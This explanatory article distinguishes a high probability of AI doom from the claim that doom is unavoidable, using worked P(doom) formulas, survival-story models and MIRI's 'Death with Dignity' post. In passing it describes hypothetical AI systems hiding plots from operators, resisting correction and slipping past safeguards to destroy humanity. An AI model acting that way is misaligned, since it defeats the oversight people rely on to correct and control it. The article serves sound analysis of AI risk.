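# A high probability of AI doom and the claim that doom can no longer be averted

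## What is the difference between a likely catastrophe and an unavoidable one?

Some researchers and campaigners think that AI will probably kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. A stronger belief is that nothing anyone does now can prevent this. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

The same difference arises in medicine. Suppose one patient has a tumour that will probably kill her unless a surgeon removes it. She has no insurance, the nearest surgeon has a long waiting list, and her doctor doubts that she will have the operation in time. A second patient has a fatal disease that no treatment can cure. The doctor expects both of them to die, but the first patient's family still has good reason to start raising money right away, because an operation could save her.

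Suppose the first patient has a 90% chance of dying without surgery, a 20% chance of dying with it, and a 10% chance of getting it. Her overall chance of dying is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. That figure is high mostly because the doctor thinks she is unlikely to get the surgery. If her family can get her into the operating theatre, it falls to 20%. The second patient's chance of dying is 100% whatever the family does.

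Here, a *high estimate* is the view that an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, or P(catastrophe) > 1/2. The *locked-in claim* is the view that catastrophe will follow whatever anyone now does. This means that P(catastrophe | a), the probability of catastrophe given that people take action a, is practically 1 for every action a still open to them. The locked-in claim implies a high estimate, but not the reverse. If even one available action would make catastrophe much less likely, the locked-in claim is false, but the high estimate may still be correct because people may never take that action.

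### What P(doom) measures

Here, *catastrophe* means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. People in the field often call this "doom", and a person's P(doom) is the probability they assign to it. Axios explained the term to general readers as insiders' shorthand and warned that there is no scientific way to work out the odds (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

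A p(doom) figure is a degree of belief. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a sports fan's hunch: someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never played each other. Speakers also differ on whether doom includes dystopias in which people survive as well as extinction, and whether it includes disasters from people misusing AI as well as those from AI with the wrong goals. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), wanted people who work on these risks to drop the term, partly because speakers leave its time limits and conditions unstated.

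The word "doom" can also mislead. In ordinary English a doomed ship is one that nobody can save, so P(doom) can sound like the probability that humanity is past saving. AISafety.info says the figure is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not that it is inevitable. But it also cites a complaint by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen that people in the AI industry use the concept fatalistically, as if their own choices did not affect the probability.

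The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term p(doom), in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and AI. Tyler was a sceptic, and was writing about the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and one of his guesses was that doom sells. LessWrong's readers and AI researchers took up the abbreviation, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to speak about the danger from AI.

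### Available actions and the point of no return

The most serious warnings concern *superintelligence*. *The Problem* (2024), by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines this as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Nobody has built such a system yet, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that current models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

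An *available action* is anything that a person, a company, a government or a group of governments could still do to prevent the catastrophe, however unlikely they are to do it. Someone may put the chance of an effective treaty against superintelligence at 2% and still count the treaty as available. The definition is harder to apply if every government that matters would refuse to sign in any circumstances likely to arise in time. The treaty would still be physically possible, but it is unclear in what sense it would be available. Some disagreements about whether doom can still be averted are probably disagreements about what governments would be willing to do.

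The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available action can avert the catastrophe. It may come well before the catastrophe, just as a tumour can become inoperable while the patient still feels fine. The fact that everyone is alive today therefore doesn't prove that there is still time to act. It may still be possible to avert the catastrophe even when the deadline is short.

Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted on LessWrong in November 2026, argues that the deadline for averting catastrophe is very close but has not passed. Jurkovic expects superintelligence by about early 2028 if nobody slows development down. In the worst scenarios, the leading company goes through an "intelligence explosion", with AI rapidly building better AI, and fails to solve *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Jurkovic thinks that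 in a substantial share of these scenarios, avoiding catastrophe requires pausing or drastically slowing development within 6 to 12 months, which puts the last good chance between May and November 2027. Most of Jurkovic's advice is about using that time to press the AI companies to slow down voluntarily, lobby California's state government, and go to Washington if a much worse incident than any so far makes politicians willing to listen.

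The campaigner Andrea Miotti makes the same assumption in a TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). A demand to act "while we still can" makes sense only if there is still time to act.

### Three meanings of "AI doomer"

The everyday label for people with such worries is "AI doomer", and those who take a dim view of the worries often use it as an insult. It hides the difference between a high estimate and the locked-in claim almost completely. AISafety.info, in *What is an "AI doomer"?*, separates three views that can earn someone the name:

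- Extinction from AI is *plausible* enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies think this. A number of them signed a one-sentence public statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- Extinction from AI is *highly probable*. People who think this generally expect humanity to fail, and think it worth trying anyway. AISafety.info puts MIRI here.
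- Extinction from AI is *inevitable*, and not even worth trying to prevent.

AISafety.info says the fatalist view is uncommon about AI, whereas a climate "doomer" is often someone who has given up. This is an insiders' impression without a survey or count behind it, and people who want the public to take AI risk seriously have a motive to distance themselves from fatalists. Some people do say it is already too late, but pessimists who haven't given up are easy to find. In *Little Echo*, about a winter solstice gathering of people with these fears, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "We are not resigned to it". He judged that humanity is "not the favorite" and that there is much to do that could improve the odds.

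The fatalist definition also combines a factual belief, that catastrophe is inevitable, with a decision to stop resisting it. A person could hold that belief and still refuse to help build the AI, out of principle or in case the belief is wrong.

Rob Bensinger, who has long worked on MIRI's communications, tried to replace "doomer" with a scale. People with a P(doom) under 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those at around 2–20% "AGI-wary", 20–80% "AGI-alarmed" and above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a human mind can.) He suggested separate words for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, since that is partly a different question from how dangerous it is. None of these terms has caught on. The scale also doesn't distinguish people who think doom can no longer be averted from those who think it is very likely. Someone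 who is "AGI-grim" may think that a treaty would save everyone but that governments will almost certainly not sign one.

### MIRI

That "grim" combination is close to MIRI's own position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, it first aimed to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realized that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It stayed mainly a technical research group until about 2022, according to its 2025 fundraising appeal, and has since focused on warning people about the danger. Its president, Nate Soares, left an engineering job at Google to join in 2014.

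MIRI is the central case for distinguishing the two beliefs because its people have said things that suggest both. Its website calls human extinction the "default outcome", meaning what to expect if the world carries on as it is. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Reviewers still bring up the phrase. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens with it. Someone who read only these statements could reasonably conclude that MIRI had given up.

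Yet the web page with the phrase "default outcome" also calls for the world to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, and one of the key points of *The Problem* is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. In September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). In an interview with Soares, who no longer saves for retirement, Gioino (2026) reports that he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, but also said of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable" (*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

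### Locked-in technology and locked-in catastrophe

When people call AI's future inevitable, they may mean that somebody is bound to build superintelligence, or that catastrophe is bound to happen. It is possible to believe the first without believing the second, just as people in a coastal town can be certain that a hurricane is coming and still have time to evacuate.

Many people believe that superintelligence is inevitable but that its outcome is still undecided. An enthusiast can think that nothing will stop superintelligence and that it will be wonderful. A worried engineer can think that no treaty will hold and still work every day on making superintelligence safe. In the post, Jurkovic argues urgently for a pause, but also asks for some people to keep working on alignment and on ways to control AI systems, in case superintelligence does arrive soon.

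MIRI's position is nearly the reverse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean this literally, but the claim is conditional, and they hope to rally "key decision-makers". Gioino reports that Soares told his interviewer he was confident in the way that someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is sure of the result but less sure which piece will give checkmate. His confidence is about what will happen if superintelligence is built, and he wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

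If superintelligence is the only possible cause of an AI catastrophe, then doom is unavoidable only if someone will build superintelligence whatever governments, companies and voters do, and it will end in catastrophe whatever its builders do. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. A collapsed treaty negotiation makes it more likely that someone will build the technology, but it is not evidence of whether engineers can make it safe. Likewise, a failed alignment experiment has no direct bearing on whether governments can agree to stop. People might also cause a catastrophe by misusing weaker AI, which a ban on superintelligence alone would not prevent. But this only adds to what someone who believes doom is unavoidable has to show, because they must rule out every way of averting it, including those that nobody expects humanity to take.

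## What does a stated probability of doom say about whether action can help?

Nobody can work out from a researcher's P(doom) alone how much action would help, just as nobody could have worked out from the 83% chance of dying alone how much surgery would help the patient with the operable tumour.

### P(doom) as a weighted average

Take a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence. Either governments bring one about or they don't, so:

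P(doom) = P(halt) × P(doom if halt) + P(no halt) × P(doom if no halt)

The overall figure is an average of two risks, each weighted by how likely that case is.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a halt at 5%, and thinks the risk would be 10% with a halt and 95% without one. Her P(doom) is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.75%. If campaigners then raise the chance of a halt to 15%, her P(doom) falls to 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.95, or 82.25%. Each percentage point they add to the chance of a halt lowers her P(doom) by 0.85 points, because the risks with and without a halt differ by 85 points.

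Her colleague has the same P(doom), 90.75%, but he thinks a government agreement to halt wouldn't change it, so he has no reason to join the campaign.

| Chance of a halt | Her P(doom) | Her colleague's P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.75% | 90.75% |
| 15% | 82.25% | 90.75% |
| 100% | 10% | 90.75% |

We can infer little from someone's P(doom) about whether they think action can help. If they put P(doom) at 90.75% and the chance of a halt at 5%, their estimate of the risk under a halt could be anything from 0 to 100%. At 0, their estimate of the risk without a halt must be about 95.5%, and at 100% it must be about 90.3%. Two people who give the same P(doom) and the same chance of a halt can therefore disagree completely about whether a halt would save anyone, while differing by only about five points on the risk without one.

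If a halt would certainly prevent doom, P(doom) can be no higher than the chance that there is no halt, so a very high P(doom) means that a halt must be very unlikely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has one of the highest published figures, but sources disagree about what it is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 99.9%, and Axios gives 99.99%. Although these figures look similar, a P(doom) of 99% allows up to a one-in-100 chance of a halt that would save everyone, while 99.99% allows at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Even a figure this high doesn't show whether the person who holds it thinks that a halt would fail or that governments will never agree to one.

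The locked-in claim is true only if the risk is close to 1 under every available action, including a breakthrough in alignment or a voluntary slowdown by the companies. The colleague in the example claims much less. He thinks a halt would make no difference, but he may have high hopes for alignment research, and he gives humanity a 9.25% chance in any case.

An outcome can also be beyond anyone's influence without being certain. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a 30% chance of hitting the Earth next month, and no rocket can reach it in time. It will probably miss, but nobody can change the odds. The claim that doom is locked in combines two separate beliefs: that it will happen and that nobody can change it.

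An estimate of the risk "if halt" can be misleading about whether a halt would help. Governments might be much more likely to agree to a halt after a horrifying accident, which would also be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought. The risk in worlds where a halt happens could therefore be high even if halts work well. The useful number for deciding what to do is the risk if people bring about a halt and everything else stays as it was.

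### Four survival stories

A halt is only one of the things that could save humanity. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If either premise is false, humanity survives. The paper describes two ways each premise could fail, and a difficulty with each way.

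- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. But companies are spending heavily on improving AI, and once it reaches roughly human level it can help to improve itself. Millions of merely human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons might be dangerous enough anyway.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. The whole world would have to agree to this, although each country and company would gain from carrying on.
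- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict here, because resources are scarce and because people will try to control the AI.
- *Oversight*: some AI systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safety mechanisms have to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

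To turn the stories into a number, Cappelen and colleagues compare them to four coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, there is a technical plateau and humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second coin, which represents a ban, and so on. Doom requires four tails, so P(doom) is the product of the four chances of tails. Each of these is a conditional probability. For example, the chance of heads on the alignment coin is the chance that alignment succeeds given that AI has already become extremely powerful.

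The paper tries this out on some fictional characters, who give each story a different chance of success once the earlier ones have failed:

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
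| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Disagreements multiply quickly. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success, and the pessimist's P(doom) comes out 6,561 times as high. A hesitant pessimist, who puts each story somewhere between 5% and 25%, gets a P(doom) anywhere from 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

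Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get P(doom) below about 5%. For example, someone might be 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. That leaves a 20% chance that it does, so to keep P(doom) at 5% or lower, they also have to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would prevent doom in that case.

One weakness of this method is that the result depends on how many survival stories Cappelen and colleagues thought of. If the pessimist adds a fifth story and gives it a 10% chance too, P(doom) drops from about 66% to 59%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that readers could add "other survival stories", but doubt that this would be enough to support strong optimism. They also consider a period of a few thousand years, far longer than most people who quote a P(doom) have in mind, so a ban has to last for millennia to count as a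 cultural plateau. If researchers solved alignment during a twenty-year halt, that would presumably count as an alignment story. Their definition of doom covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a future in which AI holds political control and people otherwise live more or less as they like.

The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for the locked-in claim. Someone who says that nothing can avert doom has to rule out all four stories and show that no action could make any of them come true. This takes much more confidence than ordinary pessimism. If the four stories are equally likely, a P(doom) of 99% requires each to have only about a 0.25% chance, whereas the pessimist gives each a 10% chance. Action could still help a lot under the pessimist's estimates. If campaigners could raise the chance of a lasting ban from 10%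 to 50%, the pessimist's P(doom) would fall from about 66% to 36%.

The technical plateau differs from the other three stories because it requires very little action. If the science is too hard, people survive without a treaty or a safety team. Suppose someone gives the technical plateau a 30% chance and regards the other stories as hopeless. Their P(doom) is 70%, only slightly above the pessimist's, yet they think all anyone can do is wait and see, like the people watching the asteroid. To conclude that doom is locked in, they would also need an argument from computer science that AI is certain to become powerful enough.

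The other three stories each call for different work, and work on one can undermine another. In an example from the paper, engineers in 2030 stop a powerful AI from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a more capable system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone counting on a ban should plan how to use an accident, or a near miss, to win one, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. In the formula, a single action can lower both P(doom if no halt) and the chance of a halt, so whether it helps overall depends on the sizes of both changes.

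### Which published estimates state their conditions?

MIRI's best-known estimate is conditional. *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". This is roughly P(doom if no halt) in the formula. Calculating an overall P(doom) also requires the chance of an aggressive response and the risk if there is one. Someone might accept 90% as the risk without a response, but think governments are as likely as not to respond and that this would cut the risk to 10%. Their P(doom) would be 50%, because they agree with MIRI about the danger of superintelligence but have much more faith in governments.

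The condition easily gets lost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, at above 95% and Yampolskiy at 99.9%, along with figures for six other people, without conditions for any of them. It does warn that such estimates are hard to compare, because many experts don't specify a time period, they mean different things by "doom", and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about alignment and how institutions will respond.

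Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". He wrote that most people could then die. His statement is compatible with any P(doom), because he didn't say how likely he thinks people are to build superintelligence that way.

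An estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, got far more attention. Replying to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). His estimate specifies an outcome and a period, which is more than most people offer, but not what he assumed about policy. He may have averaged over everything governments might do, or he may have assumed that the companies would carry on as they are. If he meant the second, and he thinks governments may well step in, his overall P(doom) could be lower than 10%.

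NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* noted that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that he rated the risk from existing models as "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. His number therefore also depends on whether and how soon companies build such systems.

The period may have changed when the estimate was repeated. Less than two weeks later, an Irish Times column headlined *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether to bother with a pension. Ten years from Hubinger's post is 2036, but Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", so the headline may combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage. If so, it gives the same risk for less than half the time, which would leave governments much less time to act.

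Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance of doom at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says the number isn't precise and reflects how many basic questions about AI safety remain unsettled. In the same sentence as the 50%, he writes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he then calls for a pause. He clearly rejects the claim that doom can no longer be averted. It is less clear whether the 50% accounts for a possible pause. If it already allows for a decent chance of one, he must think the risk without a pause is higher. If it is the risk without a pause, his overall P(doom) is lower than 50%, as long as he thinks a pause would help and might happen.

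Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, may be the best illustration of the problem. MIRI quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes an April 2024 statement in which he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. Axios gives his estimate as 10–20%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%. He could have changed his mind or been answering different questions, since an existential threat with no deadline covers much more than extinction within 20 years. According to Axios, Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

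### What surveys of P(doom) ask

A survey should avoid some of these problems, since everyone answers the same question. The largest survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts. Its organisers ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, one version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

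Like the individual estimates, the wording gives no deadline and doesn't specify what researchers should assume about governments. A researcher who answered 5% could have thought that superintelligence is fairly safe, or that it is deadly but governments will stop it in time. People with these two views would want completely different policies. Newspapers and campaigners often quote another result, a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. It includes a deadline but still doesn't separate the two views.

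Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the AI Impacts question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The respondents were audience members at a talk that Soares, MIRI's president, gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was about 50%.

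That is about three times the researchers' mean, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the instruction. Kestin and Soares say the instruction may have pushed the answers up. They also point out that these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, that they picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, and that AI had advanced a lot since 2023. To isolate the effect of the wording, someone would have to randomly assign the two versions to people from the same group.

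The Harvard questionnaire also covers only one side of the formula. It had no question about how high the risk would be if governments did intervene, so the answers don't show how much difference the audience thought a halt would make. However, 93% agreed in the same questionnaire that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That suggests most of them thought the risk could be reduced, since they would otherwise have had little reason to agree. In a better survey, each person would estimate the risk twice, first assuming that companies carry on unimpeded and then assuming that governments enforce a halt. People deciding whether to campaign for a halt need to know the difference between the two estimates.

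### The case for dropping the single number

King describes his argument in *Stop talking about p(doom)* as "complete speculation" informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, but his point about ambiguity is hard to dispute. He notes that P(doom) might mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after somebody builds AGI, or shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. Depending on the meaning, the main question is whether language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. Two people can compare their P(doom) estimates without finding out which of these questions they disagree about.

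A commenter on King's post gave an example of two people who mean different things by P(doom). Alice says hers is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose its power to AI. Bob says his is 5%, so building AI is worth the risk, but he is counting only extinction. He is 95% sure that humanity will lose its power, and he is willing to accept that. Alice thinks they disagree about what will happen, but they actually disagree about what would be acceptable.

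King's other objections are about persuasion. Opponents find it easy to dismiss a P(doom) as a made-up number, and some then reject probabilities for one-off events altogether. The term has also become a way for people who worry about AI to signal that they belong to the same group, and people who don't share the worry find it easy to attack. With a general audience, he would rather say that companies are gambling with people's lives on an unproven technology.

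Axios reports that inside a lab, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The outsiders' reaction seems more reasonable, since 10% is a poor way to say "we have no idea" if that is all it means. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models AI and economic growth, calls such figures "guesstimates" and offers only rough numbers "vaguely linked" to what the experts have said.

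Stating the conditions would not remove all the disagreement. Field surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates range from almost zero to 99%, and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This probably explains some of the spread.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* defends even subjective estimates of the probability of doom as a guide to which problems deserve attention, and a rough overall figure may be enough for that purpose. If knowledgeable people put the risk at 10% or at 50%, it deserves a great deal of attention either way. But choosing between actions requires an estimate of how much each would change the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's case for getting mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman argues that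 if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would save over eight million lives in expectation. This argument doesn't require an overall P(doom), because it depends only on how much the work would reduce the risk.

An estimate is more useful if it gives the risk with and without a particular action. Someone might say, "I think there's a 95% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 if companies carry on, and a 10% chance if governments enforce a halt from next year." The start date matters. Scribner lists slowing development, regulating it and restricting what AI systems can access as ways to reduce the danger, and warns that they get harder to use as the systems become more capable. A halt that would cut the risk to 10% starting in 2027 might cut it only to 60% if it started in 2030, and wouldn't reduce it at all after the point of no return.

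## Did MIRI's "Death with Dignity" post say that nothing could be done?

The post came close to saying that nothing could be done. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, under a title announcing MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. In the summary at the top, he wrote that "survival is unattainable", which amounts to claiming that doom can no longer be averted. But further down he urged people to keep working on the problem, because their work might still save humanity if he was wrong about something fundamental.

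### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky began with the research meant to make AI safe, writing that MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it. He thought Paul Christiano's schemes had no chance of working before Google's DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah's research on what goes on inside neural networks might at best let someone at DeepMind give a speculative warning that a system was planning to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky expected managers to carry on anyway, reasoning that the warning might be wrong, that competitors were close behind, and that if the pessimists were right, nobody could do anything about it. The post thus presents fatalism as one of the excuses used by the people who end the world. Even if the more careful companies, DeepMind and Anthropic, both backed off, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world about a year later.

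Yudkowsky thought that with prospects this bad, people who measure themselves by whether they save the world would lose heart, since "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He proposed that they count "dignity" instead. People earn dignity by improving humanity's log-odds of survival, so doubling a one-in-a-million chance earns about as much as doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance. A researcher who doesn't expect to save anyone can still expect to earn some dignity.

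A later summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, explains that people who think nothing they do is likely to work often do nothing at all, even when some actions are better than others. They could motivate themselves by believing that the odds are decent, but a false belief about the odds tends to distort their other beliefs and lead to silly decisions. Yudkowsky's solution was to change the goal while still believing that success is unlikely.

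Most of the post is his answers to imaginary questioners. The first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, and asks how that would improve the odds. But he admits he is trying a little less hard than before, having partly burned himself out when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%.

Another questioner has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, and wants to act as if it will work because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky rejects this because people who allow themselves one convenient assumption soon allow themselves several more, and end up making plans for a world that doesn't exist. If humanity does survive, he expects it to be because people kept facing the facts and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He also advises against wailing in the streets, lying to keep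 people calm, and extreme or unethical acts, which he says would not save the world.

The last questioner notices the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then adds that it is a preview of what he might have to say later if matters really become that desperate. The questioner, confused, asks how to choose which version to believe, and Yudkowsky replies that they should work out what is true.

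### How far the text invites a fatalist reading

The 0% can't be literal. If humanity's chance of survival were exactly zero, no project could double it and nobody could earn any dignity. Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky imagines a scheme whose chance of success looks more like 0.1% than 0, so he was evidently rounding down. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a Secular Solstice speech that borrows the passage, has "approximately 0%" instead, though the speaker was unsure how seriously to take any of it.

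But even allowing for rounding, his position is close to the locked-in claim, which requires only practical certainty. Yudkowsky considers alignment research, research into the workings of neural networks and voluntary restraint by the leading companies, and rejects each as a way to survive. He allows that enough dignity might add up to survival "in principle", but immediately warns readers not to get their hopes up. That leaves the chance that his whole picture is mistaken in some helpful way. He doesn't put a number on that chance, and he points out that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes.

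Yudkowsky is much clearer about what people should do. He says that fighting a little longer earns a little more dignity, and that the point of earning it is to be in a better position if an unexpected hope appears. He comes very close to the fatalist's belief but rejects the fatalist's decision to stop trying. Reading the post as a recommendation to surrender misses his first answer, though it is fairly accurate to say that he considers humanity's fate practically settled.

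Yudkowsky deserves a good share of the blame for the first misunderstanding too. "Death with dignity" is a familiar phrase for terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. He used it in the title, wrote "survival is unattainable" in the summary, and didn't explicitly reject giving up until well into a very long post. He also published the post on April Fools' Day and gave an evasive answer about whether he was joking.

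### "Miracles" in the 2021 discussions

Yudkowsky had been talking about dying with dignity for months before the post. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects excerpts from six conversations that MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022. In most of them, dignity is a measure of how sensibly people behave as disaster approaches. One describes an undignified death, in which an AI stops visibly plotting against its operators and they congratulate themselves on their latest training method. In a more dignified version, the operators are alarmed by the first signs of trouble and try to align the AI. They fail, and if they hold back, somebody else goes ahead.

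The earliest passage on the list comes from *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of a chat Yudkowsky held that September with invited guests, nearly all anonymous. One guest asked how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he were dictator. Yudkowsky said he didn't know. He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and he saw no way out through hard work alone, so people could only hope for a "miracle" and prepare for it.

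MIRI's page about the conversations describes "miracle" as Yudkowsky's hyperbolic term for a "positive model violation", meaning that the world turns out to differ from his understanding of it in a way that helps. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later added that the word didn't mean an event of negligible probability, as it would in ordinary English.

A reader on LessWrong illustrated the idea with a lottery. Winning with a ticket is a surprise, but winning without one would show that you had misunderstood how lotteries work. Such a win practically never happens, because people understand lotteries very well. Nobody understands the future of AI nearly as well, so the reader thought it reasonable to expect some of Yudkowsky's assumptions to fail. For example, powerful AI systems might readily accept correction from people, which Yudkowsky expected them to resist.

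No particular miracle seemed likely enough to bet on, so Yudkowsky favoured preparations that would be useful in many cases. He wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run sizeable AI experiments without publishing the results. He also wanted DeepMind and other labs to let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion. He argued that even a miraculous breakthrough in alignment would take time to put into practice, and that if the methods for building AGI had already leaked, some careless group would build it first.

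The same transcript shows how Yudkowsky then regarded government action, which he left out of the April post. Asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he said it was technical. He said that a few coordinated projects, or even a few major governments that weren't willing to start nuclear wars over it, could not stop somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later. A guest objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could in theory agree not to build it. Yudkowsky answered that Earth was never going to coordinate that well. He treated a worldwide halt as physically possible but politically unachievable, and much of his hopelessness depended on that judgement.

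Yudkowsky also saw little point in frightening the public. He said it might buy some delay, but asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He took a softer line in a preface he added for publication, after the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't attempt it. He wrote there that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that ending the world a year later was better than ending it at once. "Maybe the horse will sing," he added, referring to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year.

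### What MIRI said it meant

Several readers of the April post asked what it implied about MIRI. One complained that the joking gave Yudkowsky a way to deny being serious about extreme claims, and that despite the title he had said almost nothing about what MIRI would do differently.

In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger replied that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. He said the title was funny because thinking that humanity will probably die is not a strategy. He described the rest as an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, with no more exaggeration than usual, and not a preview of something Yudkowsky might say later. This contradicts Yudkowsky's last answer, so anyone who had taken comfort from that answer was mistaken.

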